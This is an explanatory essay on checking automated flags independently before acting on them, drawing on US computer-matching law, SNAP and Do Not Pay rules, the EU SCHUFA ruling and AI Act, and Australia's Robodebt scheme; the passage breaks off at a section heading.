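# Independent verification before acting on another automated system's flag

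## Computer matching and the step between a flag and an action

Many decisions about people begin with a flag, which is an automated system's output indicating that a person, record or event probably meets some condition, such as fraud or non-residence. For example, a bank's software may mark a payment as suspicious, or a welfare agency's software may mark a claimant as possibly employed. The system that produces the flag is the upstream system, and the office, program or AI agent that receives it and decides what to do is the downstream agent. The downstream agent can go straight to a consequential action, meaning a step that changes someone's money, rights, access or records, or is hard to undo. Or it can first seek independent verification, which means confirming the specific fact behind the flag from evidence that does not share the flag's likely source of error. Welfare offices have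 faced this choice since the 1970s.

Suppose a state pays a benefit to parents with little or no income. Once a month, a program compares the list of recipients with employers' payroll files and prints every Social Security number that appears in both. One of those numbers belongs to a woman who, according to the payroll file, has a job. The matching program is the upstream system, her number on the printout is the flag, and the welfare office is the downstream agent. Stopping her payment would be a consequential action. Calling the employer to ask whether she works there, when she started and how much she earns would be independent verification. Rerunning the program on the same files would not be, because a wrong number in the payroll file would produce the same flag again.

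Computer matching is a search for people who appear in more than one set of computerized records, according to *Federal Government Information Technology*, a 1986 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which then advised the US Congress. Practitioners call each result a match or a "hit". In the procedure OTA described, staff must then check every hit by hand to see whether both records concern the same person and, if so, whether there is cause to believe that person committed fraud.

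### Project Match

In the early 1970s, a few American states began matching people on Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then the main cash benefit for poor families, against state wage records. Ortiz (2022), in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, identifies Project Match as the first major federal program. Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, announced it in November 1977. To find government employees who were drawing AFDC fraudulently, his department compared welfare rolls from 18 states, New York City, the District of Columbia and parts of Virginia with federal payroll files. According to Roger Clarke's (1994) technical history of matching, the project covered roughly 78% of all AFDC recipients and about 3 million federal employees.

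The agencies that held the personnel files did not want to hand them over. The general counsel of the Civil Service Commission objected that the data had not been collected to detect welfare abuse, and that at such an early stage no "degree of probability" of an offence justified disclosing facts about a particular person. The commission eventually gave way. Lawyers in Califano's own department worried that the results would have to go to the employing departments for verification, which raised further privacy questions. The people planning the match therefore already knew that other departments would need to check its output.

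The program produced 33,000 raw hits, which the department cut to 7,100. It investigated 638 of those internally, and 55 led to prosecutions. Clarke counts only about 35 convictions, all for minor offences, with no prison sentences and less than $10,000 in fines.

Those numbers show a backlog in follow-up. By March 1978, four months after the announcement, the department had its 7,100 names and, according to OTA, so much information that officials could not follow it up adequately. The numbers can't be read as an error rate, because most of the 7,100 cases never reached an investigator and an overpayment can be real without being a crime.

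### The argument of 1984

Matching spread anyway, with strong support from the Reagan administration. OTA estimated that the number of federal matches nearly tripled between 1980 and 1984. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, also favoured matching. Its 1982 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Computer Matching To Detect Error, Waste, and Fraud in Government Programs*, described the technique as a systematic and efficient way to identify *possible* erroneous payments (emphasis added).

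In June 1984 *Communications of the ACM*, the journal of the main American computing society, printed two opposing articles on computer matching. The editors' introduction, *Computer matching*, asked whether the practice should be banned. Richard Kusserow, Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services, argued that the government needed matching to root out waste and fraud. John Shattuck of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that it threatened individual rights.

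Kusserow could point to savings from matching. A year earlier he had reported on Project Spectre, which matched Social Security payments against Medicare's death records. It had recovered about $7.5 million, and he expected it to save $25.2 million over time. This is about as favourable a case as matching offers, because "these payments should stop" follows almost directly from "this person has died".

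Shattuck's side of the argument was partly about purpose. The Privacy Act of 1974 let an agency share personal records without consent for a "routine use", one compatible with the reason for collecting them. The Justice Department had defended Project Match as law enforcement. Opponents replied that a hunt for criminals was hardly a routine use of a payroll file, a point for which OTA cites Shattuck's Senate testimony of 1982. Behind it stood a broader objection, which OTA laid out in constitutional terms. The police normally need some suspicion of a particular person before they search, whereas a match searches everyone in the file and finds its suspects afterwards. The people it picks out may hear nothing until the agency has decided to act against them. (OTA thought these questions serious, and also thought that the courts of the day offered little protection on any of them.)

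The two men disagreed about whether to run matches, but Kusserow's practical advice is more revealing about what to do with a flag. He suggested that in large matches, officials need to analyze only a sample of the hits to verify the matching process, and should then take corrective measures, "proceeding cautiously against any individual where doubt exists."

An inspector general would understandably want this, because verification is the most expensive part of matching and its yield varies widely. OTA reproduced figures for a match between tax and Labor Department records in which staff verification cost $1,000,000, equipment and data processing cost $150,000, and the match identified $103,000 in overpayments. In a match between federal personnel and Social Security records, verification cost about $94,000 and the overpayments came to $9.1 million.

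But a sample shows only how accurate the matches are overall, not which ones are wrong. If 99 hits in 100 are right, acting on 10,000 hits would still stop payments to about 100 people in error. Checking hits "where doubt exists" doesn't help much either, because a false hit looks exactly like a true one until somebody opens the file. Congress rejected sampling alone in 1988, when the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act required agencies to verify a match before they cut a federal benefit.

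### Why an accurate matcher can be mostly wrong

The harm from acting on unverified flags depends on their precision, the share that turn out to be correct. Precision can differ greatly from the matcher's accuracy.

Suppose 1,000 of the 1,000,000 people on a benefit are ineligible, and a matcher catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It produces 950 true flags and, from the 999,000 eligible people, 9,990 false ones. Only about 9% of the 10,940 people it flags are ineligible, even though it classifies about 99% of the million correctly.

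In general, if *p* is the share of people who are ineligible (the base rate), *s* the share of those whom the matcher catches, and *f* the share of eligible people whom it flags by mistake, then

precision = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is small, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. Changing one number at a time shows what helps:

| Ineligible, per 1,000,000 | Share caught | Eligible people wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Precision |
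|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 120,000 | 95% | 1% | 114,000 | 8,800 | 93% |

Catching every ineligible person barely changes the share of flags that are correct. Cutting false flags to a tenth raises that share a great deal, but only to about half. The last row uses a base rate of 12%, the share of assisted households that the US housing department believed to be ineligible or overpaid, according to a 1988 estimate that Clarke quotes. When the same software is used on this different population, most flags are correct. An office therefore cannot apply one program's precision figure to another, even if the software is identical.

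OTA asked federal agencies what percentage of their hits they had verified as accurate, and the answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. The Commerce Department looked for its own employees among people collecting unemployment benefits, got 98 hits from 22,000 records, and verified about 10% of the hits as accurate. The Veterans Administration verified about 23% of its 5,166 hits. The Education Department, which matched federal employees against delinquent student loans, reported that all 46,860 of its hits were accurate.

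These numbers are rough because, for most matches, the agencies either did not know the figure or could not supply it, and a hit that nobody followed up may have counted as unverified. Still, the housing department's figures suggest that 1% is a low estimate of the rate of false flags. In matches of tenants in five cities, up to 54% of records produced a hit, but valid hits did not exceed 29% of records in any city. So in at least one city, about a quarter of all records produced an invalid hit.

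### Wrong record, wrong person, wrong conclusion

The arithmetic gives the number of false flags but not the cause of each one. The cause matters to anyone checking them, because a false flag can arise in three quite different ways.

The record may be wrong. A clerk types $9,000 where the payslip has $900, or an employer leaves someone on the payroll file after she has quit. A match finds that two records conflict, but the conflict alone does not show which one is wrong.

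A record can also be accurate but belong to someone else. Clarke explains that a matching algorithm only infers that two records concern the same person. The inference is fairly safe when both files contain a reliable number, although OTA noted that Social Security numbers were often inaccurate in early matches. It is much weaker when the program has to rely on names, because people use nicknames, misspell names and change them when they marry. Designers therefore loosen the comparison, and one phonetic method that Clarke describes might treat Clarke, Cleary, Klug and Klerk as equivalent. A looser comparison finds true matches that a strict one would miss, but it may also add false ones.

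The third possibility is that the record is accurate and concerns the right person, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Clarke treats this inference as a separate step from the matching. A person can appear on both the unemployment roll and a payroll without having committed fraud, because the job may have started after the benefit stopped. Similarly, some disability pensions are payable to people who work. Australia's Robodebt scheme made this mistake on a national scale by treating annual income as proof of fortnightly income.

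Massachusetts ran into at least two of the three in 1982, when it matched welfare recipients against bank records. The match identified about 600 people with more in the bank than the rules allowed, and about 160 of them received notices that their benefits would end. More than 110 of those notices were based on what OTA calls "erroneous information". OTA's two examples are an inaccurate Social Security number, which can link one person's savings to another person's welfare file, and an account holding money in trust for burial expenses. OTA counts both as bad data, but the record of the burial account could have been accurate in name and amount even though the recipient was not free to spend the money.

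A phone call to the bank would have caught only one of the two errors. Asking for the account holder's name and date of birth would have exposed the wrong number. The same call would have confirmed every detail of the burial account, and the office would then have ended the benefit with more confidence than before. To catch that error, somebody has to ask what the money is for, and the recipient is the person most likely to know.

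The same situation arises when AI agents (programs built on language models that take their own actions to carry out tasks) pass results to one another, because the receiving agent often gets a conclusion without the evidence behind it. Like the welfare office, that agent must then decide whether to act on the conclusion or look for its own evidence.

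## Laws that require a check before a match is acted on

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 covers many American benefit programs. Under the Act, an agency that identifies someone through a computer match may not change the person's benefit until it has confirmed the facts behind the match and given the person time to dispute them. The rule is part of the Privacy Act, at 5 U.S.C. § 552a(p). It binds the agency that supplies the records, the agency that receives them, and any state or local office that gets them from a federal agency.

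### From match to adverse action

The procedure has five steps:

1. The agency runs the match and finds a discrepancy, such as a benefit recipient who also appears in a payroll file.
2. It independently verifies the information, which means "investigation and confirmation of specific information relating to an individual".
3. It sends the person a notice that states its findings and explains that she can contest them.
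4. It waits. If the program has its own legal deadline for replies, that deadline applies. Otherwise the person has 30 days from the date of the notice.
5. Only then may it suspend, end, reduce or finally deny the benefit, or take any other adverse action because of the match.

Because step 5 includes suspension, an agency can't freeze a payment while it checks the match. The matcher in the first row of the earlier table flagged 950 ineligible people and 9,990 eligible ones. If the benefit is $800 a month and the check takes a month, the agency would pay $760,000 to ineligible people while it waited, but freezing every flagged payment would withhold about $8 million from eligible people.

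The statute requires steps 2, 3 and 4 before step 5 but does not expressly say in what order they must happen. The only sign of an order is that the notice must state the agency's findings, which implies that the agency investigates first. If the agency sends the notice before investigating, the recipient's answer takes the place of an investigation, and someone who never opens the notice may get no investigation at all.

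Congress originally gave everyone 30 days to reply. Some programs already had shorter deadlines, and a 1990 amendment let them keep those deadlines, as Ortiz explains.

Much of the work has to happen before the first record moves. The two agencies must sign a matching agreement that sets out how they will verify results, what they know about the accuracy of the records, and how much money they expect to save. A Data Integrity Board, a committee of senior officials that every agency involved in matching must set up, approves the agreement for up to 18 months and can extend it by a year. The agency's inspector general sits on the board but may not chair it. (This seems a sensible precaution, given how keenly inspectors general such as Kusserow had promoted matching.)

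Enforcement depends largely on the agency that supplies the data. It cannot share records if it has reason to believe that the recipient is skipping verification, and it cannot renew an agreement until the recipient has certified that it complied. But this provision does not require the supplier to investigate. The boards must review their agencies' matching programs every year, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring routine inspections.

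### Amount, access and period

For matches about money, Congress requires the agency to confirm, where applicable, the amount of the asset or income, whether the person actually has or had access to it for her own use, and when she had it. Each check can catch a different kind of mistaken flag.

| What the agency must confirm | Error it can expose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The record is wrong | A clerk typed $9,000 where the payslip has $900 |
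| Access for the person's own use | The record belongs to someone else, or the conclusion does not follow | A mistyped number links her to a stranger's savings; her own account holds money in trust for a burial |
| Period | The conclusion does not follow | Her job started after her benefit stopped |

An employer or a bank can often confirm an amount over the phone, but access is harder to confirm. A call that confirmed only the balance and the owner of the Massachusetts burial account would not satisfy the access part of the federal test.

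The period matters most when a record covers a long stretch of time. Suppose a man earned $12,000 last year, all of it between July and December, and drew benefits from January to June. The annual record has the right person and the right amount, yet it gives the office no reason to reclaim a cent. The office would discover this only by asking when he was paid. (Australia's Robodebt scheme, which spread annual income evenly over the year, would have credited him with about $460 in every fortnight, including those in which he had nothing.)

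The House committee that handled the 1990 amendment wanted this much work because, in its view, nobody should lose a benefit merely because of a "raw hit", and there can be "no general presumption that information obtained from a computer is necessarily correct" (quoted in Ortiz).

Some agencies repeat the warning when they share data, so the office that receives a flag also learns that nobody has checked it yet. The federal government keeps a directory of newly hired workers, which state unemployment offices use to find claimants who have gone back to work. In the matching agreement that Ortiz cites, the state acknowledges that a directory record is not conclusive evidence of a person's job or address, and promises to verify the record before cutting a benefit.

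The test works well for income and savings but poorly for other matches. If a match suggests that a recipient has died or gone to prison, there is no amount to confirm. The agency then has only the general duty to investigate and confirm the specific fact on which it means to act, and the statute lists no questions for it to answer.

### When an agency may skip the check

As passed in 1988, the Act required agencies to verify any information they meant to use against someone. Two years later Congress let Data Integrity Boards waive that step if the information consists only of the person's identification and the amount of benefits the supplying agency paid under a federal program, and if there is "a high degree of confidence" that it is accurate.

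Drawing the line there makes sense. If Social Security needs to know how large a pension the Department of Veterans Affairs pays someone, the department's own payment record is about the best evidence available, and a second source would probably have copied the figure from it.

Staff instructions in the Social Security Administration's *Interface Operations and Related Issues* (1997) show what the waiver permits for Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a benefit for elderly and disabled people with little money. The agency's board has found that matches with Veterans Affairs, the Railroad Retirement Board and the Office of Personnel Management meet the waiver's conditions. When such a match needs no further work, the computer system automatically enters the new figure, generates the notice and adjusts the benefit. The waiver replaces only the verification step, so recipients still have the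 right to a notice and to time to contest it. These rights are now their only protection against an error.

Even when the board's confidence in the accuracy of a pension record is justified, the record can be matched to the wrong person's SSI claim.

Under the other exception, an agency may take any appropriate action that the rule would otherwise forbid if it determines that public health or safety "may be adversely affected or significantly threatened" during the notice period. Suppose a match indicates that a home-care worker paid by a federal program has a conviction for assaulting a patient. If the match is right, thirty days is a long time to leave her on the job. It makes sense to let the agency act without waiting, and the exception's reference to the notice period suggests that this is what Congress had in mind. But the wording also lets the agency act without verifying the match,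 and nothing in the provision requires it to do so after the emergency has passed.

### Matches outside the Act

The Act covers computerized comparisons used to establish eligibility for federal benefits or to recover payments or debts under those programs, as well as computerized comparisons of federal personnel and payroll records. It does not cover paper files compared by hand. It also does not cover matches about people who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, because the Privacy Act protects only those two groups.

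Congress also explicitly excluded many kinds of matches. Some exclusions are harmless here, such as the one for statistical research that is never used to make decisions about particular people. Others affect people with a lot to lose. They cover many tax matches, background checks for security clearances, and matches by a criminal law enforcement agency gathering evidence against a named suspect. In 2010 Congress added an exemption for the health department's matches for fraud, waste and abuse, and in 2016, as Ortiz recounts, it added one for matches that inspectors general run for their audits and investigations. Project Match might well fall under one of these exemptions today.

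Guidance from the White House budget office (OMB) also exempts an agency from the Act when it compares its own records with each other and acts against people who are not federal personnel. The Social Security Administration accordingly tells its staff that the Act's verification rules do not apply to comparisons with its own benefit and earnings files. The agency may still check those matches, but the Act does not require it to.

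The definition refers to "any computerized comparison" but gives no minimum number of records, so agencies have had to decide for themselves whether looking up a single applicant counts. GAO found in 2014 that they disagreed, partly because OMB's guidance was unclear. The question matters more now that software has moved from comparing whole tapes to querying one person at a time.

### Sources that SNAP offices may act on directly

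The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), widely known as food stamps, handles the same problem by sorting its sources in advance. States may collect data on households through an exchange called the Income and Eligibility Verification System. Under the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), each item comes with information about whether anyone has checked it.

| Verified upon receipt | Unverified upon receipt |
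|---|---|
| Social Security and SSI benefits, from the Social Security Administration | Wages, from the Social Security Administration or state wage agencies |
| Cash welfare and unemployment benefits, from the agencies that run those programs | Unearned income, from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) |
| | Anything from the left column that looks questionable for a particular household |

A state can cut a household's SNAP benefit based on anything in the left column if it gives proper notice. Before acting on anything in the right column, it must verify the amount of money, whether the household had access to it, and for what period. The 1988 Act uses the same three-part test.

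The Social Security Administration appears in both columns because the sorting depends on how an agency got the information, not simply on how trustworthy the agency is. Social Security pays the benefits in the left column, so it knows their amounts firsthand, but it knows about wages only because employers report them. The IRS likewise learns about bank interest from banks, usually after the year is over.

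This sorting has two exceptions. A state must treat a normally reliable item as unverified if it has information suggesting that the item is wrong for a particular household. It may skip verification of wage data if it already has information showing that a check is unnecessary, but it may never do so for income data from the IRS. Ohio's current rule, in the Ohio Administrative Code, sorts unemployment benefits and wage records in the same way.

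A caseworker or a program can apply this rule with little effort or judgment. But, like the waiver in the 1988 Act, it doesn't catch a correct record attached to the wrong person. Under the rule, the state has no reason to open the file unless something about the case looks odd.

The weakest point is the treatment of households that do not reply. A state can verify an item by contacting the source, such as the employer, or by writing to the household. The letter must describe the information the state has received and ask for a reply within 10 days. If the household does not reply in time, the state sends a notice of adverse action, even though nobody has confirmed the amount, the household's access to it or the period. The household may have failed to reply because it moved. Phoning the employer would at least have given the state some evidence.

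SNAP's rules for prison records are closer to the 1988 Act. The Food and Nutrition Service (2012), the agency in charge of SNAP, wrote the Act's requirements into its regulations. States must check household members against records of people in custody. Under the 2013 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, they must independently verify any match, notify the household and give it an opportunity to respond before reducing its benefits. The requirement for these matches was still in force in June 2026, according to the eCFR's *Prisoner verification system (PVS)*.

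### Do Not Pay and the Numident file

In 2026, agencies that use Do Not Pay must still verify a match before acting on it, but with less paperwork than before. Do Not Pay is a Treasury portal that agencies use to compare the people and firms they are about to pay with lists of the dead, debtors, barred contractors and others. An official can look up one name, submit a whole payment file or have the system monitor a list continuously.

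A match in Do Not Pay does not by itself stop a payment. The Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments* (2026) stresses that the paying agency has to decide what the match means. Often it means little, as when a contractor barred from new federal work is still owed money under an old contract. The Defense Department reported for 2024 that most of its matches were false positives, such as a vendor whose taxpayer number happened to match a dead person's Social Security number. It judged nearly all the rest to be proper payments, and it has historically cleared every payment that the portal flagged, so by its own account the flags had a precision of zero. That figure calls for some caution because the department was judging its own payments, but a coincidental match between numbers is the kind of error that a check should catch.

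An agency can, however, have Treasury's payment software automatically stop a payment when a match meets set criteria. The Office of Personnel Management does this for what Treasury calls a "conclusive match". How safe this is depends on how good the criteria are.

President Trump ordered agencies in March 2025 to make more use of Do Not Pay. Treasury then waived the requirement for matching agreements for a broad class of Do Not Pay matches until September 10, 2029. Agencies must still sign a simpler data-sharing agreement that includes procedures for verifying results, and they must still follow the rest of the 1988 Act, including notice and the chance to contest. The duty to verify therefore remains, but the waiver removes a useful step, because a matching agreement made an agency show its board how it planned to verify results and what it knew about the data's accuracy before the match.

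Treasury announced in the Federal Register (2026) on April 10 that it had added Numident, Social Security's master file of Social Security numbers, to Do Not Pay with immediate effect. Agencies may use it only to verify the names, numbers and birth dates of people paid under health or income-support programs, including Medicaid, SNAP and unemployment insurance. That month USDA (2026), which funds SNAP, identified 12 sets of its own records that it would open to the system. A further program, comparing Treasury's own benefit records with Do Not Pay, was due to begin in June, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Expands 'Do Not Pay' Database Matching* (2026).

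Two of the three people who commented on the Numident plan worried about errors in the file and asked how anyone could correct them. Treasury replied that it would require agencies to exercise independent judgment, and to take additional steps to verify a recipient's eligibility before any adverse action "when necessary or appropriate or when required by law". It cited section 552a(p) as one such law. The check is therefore compulsory for matches that the 1988 Act covers, but for other matches the words "when necessary or appropriate" leave agencies considerable discretion. Matches against some of the portal's commercial databases may fall outside the 1988 Act, because the Privacy Act might not treat those databases as government record systems.

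A Numident mismatch also needs careful reading, because it can occur even when both agencies correctly recorded the name they were given. If a woman changes her surname when she marries and tells the SNAP office but not Social Security, the two files will show different names. A worker who phones Social Security will hear the old name again, but her marriage certificate would explain the difference.

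### The score as the decision: SCHUFA

The American rules place the burden on the agency that receives a flag. In its December 2023 judgment in Case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union placed it on the company that produces the flag.

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates a score for the probability that a person will repay and sells it to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave the score and described its method in general terms, but it withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, made the decision.

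The point mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. If the score was only preparation for a decision, as SCHUFA argued, Article 22 would not cover it. Article 22 might not cover the lender's refusal either, as long as an employee had some part in it. The lender also had to answer to the applicant but generally could not explain the score.

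To close that gap, the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient, so the score in effect determined the outcome before any bank employee saw the application.

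Article 22 still allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorizes them with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. The Court left German judges to decide whether Germany's scoring law met the second condition. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result.

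This protection is weaker than the American one in that it comes after the decision, and only if she asks for it. Nobody has to confirm in advance that the unpaid bill behind her low score was hers. But the ruling does cover cases where an office formally decides for itself but in practice repeats what it has received, which a purely downstream rule can miss.

### Two people for a biometric match

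Article 14(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires a check before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as software that compares a face on a security camera with a database of photographs. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm the identification. Formally, this is a requirement on the design of the system and its safeguards, so the duty starts with the manufacturer. The requirement does not apply to software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as the software in a passport gate.

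The two-person requirement has a wide exception. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum wherever EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a wrong identification can lead to detention or deportation. A narrower rule still covers live identification by the police. Since February 2025, Article 5 has barred them from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

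Under the act as passed, Article 14(5) would apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it and the other requirements for this class of system to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

### What the laws leave undefined

None of these laws defines independence by where the error is likely to have come from. Suppose an employer reports a mistyped wage to the state, and the welfare office phones the employer's payroll department, which reads the same figure from the same screen. The office has investigated and obtained a confirmation, and section 552a(p) does not clearly require it to ask for a payslip or bank statement instead.

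The laws also set no numerical thresholds. In 1991 OMB proposed guidance on what might justify a Data Integrity Board's "high degree of confidence" but never issued a final version, so one board could accept records that are 99% accurate while another insisted on 99.99%. In a match of 500,000 records, the first would tolerate 5,000 errors and the second 50. The Court of Justice likewise set no threshold for when a lender draws "strongly" on a score. A bank that follows the score in almost every case meets the test, but the judgment leaves unclear whether a bank that follows it in 70% of cases does.

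It is also unclear whether US law requires a person to do the checking. The House committee wrote in 1990 that it wanted to prevent computers from affecting people's rights "without human involvement", but the statute requires only that "the agency" verify the information. An agency could argue that it meets this requirement when a program queries a second database on its behalf. The AI Act explicitly requires two people, but it does not specify what evidence they must examine. Two officers could satisfy it by separately comparing the same blurred image with the same photograph, without checking where the suspect was at the time of the offence.

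## Robodebt: annual income treated as proof of fortnightly income

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government claimed money back from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients because their annual income did not seem to fit what they had reported each fortnight. Officials called the scheme Employment Income Matching and later Online Compliance Intervention, but it became known as Robodebt. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy. The main account is the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) by Catherine Holmes, who led a public inquiry that a later government set up in 2022.

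### How a tax record became a debt

The scheme had five steps:

1. The tax office supplied the income that employers had reported for each benefit recipient over a financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June.
2. Software compared that figure with the earnings the person had declared to Centrelink.
3. If the two disagreed, the department wrote to the person and told her to explain the difference online.
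4. If she did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided the figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. This is income averaging.
5. Wherever the average was high enough to reduce her benefit for a fortnight, the software counted an overpayment, and the department demanded the total back. It could deduct the money from her current benefit, seize her tax refund or send debt collectors.

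The discrepancy in step 2 was a reasonable flag, since some people do under-report their earnings. Acting on it required evidence about particular fortnights, because Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each one. The youth allowance rule, quoted in the High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026), counts income "in the fortnight in which it is first earned, derived or received". Someone with no earnings in a fortnight needs help then, whatever she earned six months earlier. In step 4 the software calculated its fortnightly figures by dividing the same annual total that had raised the flag.

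### Thirteen fortnights of work

For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December and then lose her job. She claims benefits from January to June and correctly reports earning nothing.

| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 in total |
| Earnings she declared | None required (not on benefit) | A$0 | A$0 in total |
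| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 in total |
| Apparent undeclared income | None | A$1,000 per fortnight | A$13,000 in total |

The size of the debt depends on the benefit rate and the income test. In this example, which uses invented round numbers, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. She was entitled to the full A$500 in each of her 13 fortnights, or A$6,500. Under the averaged figures, she would be entitled to only A$50 a fortnight, so the department would claim back A$5,850. With the scheme's 10% penalty, she would owe A$6,435, nearly all the benefits she had received during six months without work.

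The tax record was accurate, and it was hers. The mistake was to infer from the annual total what she had earned in a given fortnight. A query to the tax office would have returned the same A$26,000, whereas her payslips or bank statements would have shown that her pay stopped in December. The American test, which asks when the person had the income, would have caught the error. (Michigan's MiDAS system treated wages in a similar way.)

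Her debt would also have depended on the dates her employer entered on a form. Employers did not have to state a period more precise than the financial year. If hers had entered July to December, the software would have divided A$26,000 among the 13 fortnights she worked and assigned no income to the months when she was on benefit.

Averaging gives the right answer when someone earns the same amount in every fortnight of the period. Peter Whiteford, who analysed DSS data for the Royal Commission, wrote in Austaxpolicy that this was rare. Among recipients who had earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year, compared with around 5% for Newstart (the main unemployment payment) and Austudy (a student payment), and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. In most groups, more than 80% of people with variable income had periods when it differed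 from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

Whiteford's figures show that the assumption behind the calculation was false for at least nine in ten of the earners he studied, and the government could have learned this from its own data before sending any letters. The figures don't show what share of the debts were wrong, because people with irregular pay can also misreport it.

Students were especially exposed to this error because the Australian academic year starts about halfway through the tax year. Deanna Amato worked full-time for the first six months of one tax year, then stopped to study and claimed Austudy. Centrelink averaged her earnings over 12 months and decided she owed A$2,754. According to Pro Bono Australia, Centrelink sent its letters to an old address, and she learned of the debt only when the government took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87.

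### What changed in 2015

Australian agencies had used data matching and averaging for more than 30 years, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). Before Robodebt, compliance officers treated a discrepancy as the start of an investigation. Each year they selected about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and a strong likelihood of overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more detailed pay information. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that it reflected her real income.

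The Royal Commission identified five departures from this practice:

| | Earlier practice | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Tax data | A reason to review the file | Enough to raise a debt, without confirmation from the employer or the recipient |
| Burden of proof | The department had to establish that a debt existed | The recipient had to disprove it |
| Averaging | Limited use, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic unless the recipient supplied other information and the department accepted it |
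| Staff | An officer carried out each review | An online process designed to involve staff as little as possible |
| Period | Annual reviews | Several years together, going back about five |

The first change was deliberate. In March 2014 the department's compliance staff wrote a paper on "reduced verification", and Jason Ryman, a director there, asked colleagues why they needed additional verification before using data from a trusted third party. That November, an email to senior officials described the proposed method as an automated debt calculation "without verification from employers".

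In answer to Ryman's question, the tax office can be a reliable source for a person's annual income and still have no information about what she earned in a particular fortnight. SNAP's rules similarly distinguish Social Security's benefit figures from its wage data.

A departmental lawyer raised early concerns about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. Ryman wrote that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". In November 2014 his colleagues tried averaging on matches from the 2010–11 tax year and found an overpayment in 94% of them. That result was close to inevitable, so it did little to confirm the debts. The matching program had already selected people whose annual income was higher than their declarations suggested, and averaging used the same annual income to calculate the overpayments.

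The department did have a real backlog of 866,857 unexamined matches from three tax years. Its officers had been reviewing 20,000 files a year, and at that rate they would have needed more than 40 years to clear it. In September 2016, after a trial with about 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, each starting a new case.

### Silence as evidence

The department asked recipients to do the checking so that it could handle cases at that speed. The software could use a recipient's real earnings if she sent payslips, but it treated the averaged figure as correct if she sent nothing.

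Failure to reply is evidence of a debt only if people who were overpaid are more likely to ignore the department's letter than people who weren't. Suppose the department flags 1,000 people, of whom 400 were overpaid and 600 were not. If 60% of each group fail to reply, the non-repliers include 240 people who owe money and 360 who don't. The proportion who owe money is still 40%, so the department has learned nothing from the lack of replies.

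There was little reason to expect that. The letters concerned benefits from years earlier, and many former recipients had moved house or stopped checking their government online accounts. Flags may have been wrong more often among people who did not reply, because someone who had left benefits for a job was likely to have both an out-of-date address and the uneven earnings that averaging misrepresents.

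The department knew before the full launch that most people might not answer, because only about 40% of recipients made contact in its 2015 pilots. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces Holmes's conclusion that the department could therefore expect 60% of its interventions at full scale to produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

Replying did not always help either. Some people logged on, saw their employer's name and the correct total for the year, and confirmed it. Nobody had warned them that the software would then average the total over the period the employer had given, even if they had worked for only part of it. The department treated their confirmation of the amount as confirmation of when they had earned it.

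The department saved money by leaving much of the checking to recipients, although it was better placed than most of them to get the evidence. It could legally require employers to provide pay details, whereas recipients had to find payslips that could be five years old or ask former employers for them. Centrelink's own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients were embarrassed to reveal that they had been on benefits. The department also left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online.

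In January 2017 a Centrelink worker alleged that staff were not allowed to compare the system's results with evidence that a recipient or employer had already provided. The government dismissed the worker's claims as incorrect, but the department had to introduce a manual check, which Holmes took as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

### The defence of averaging

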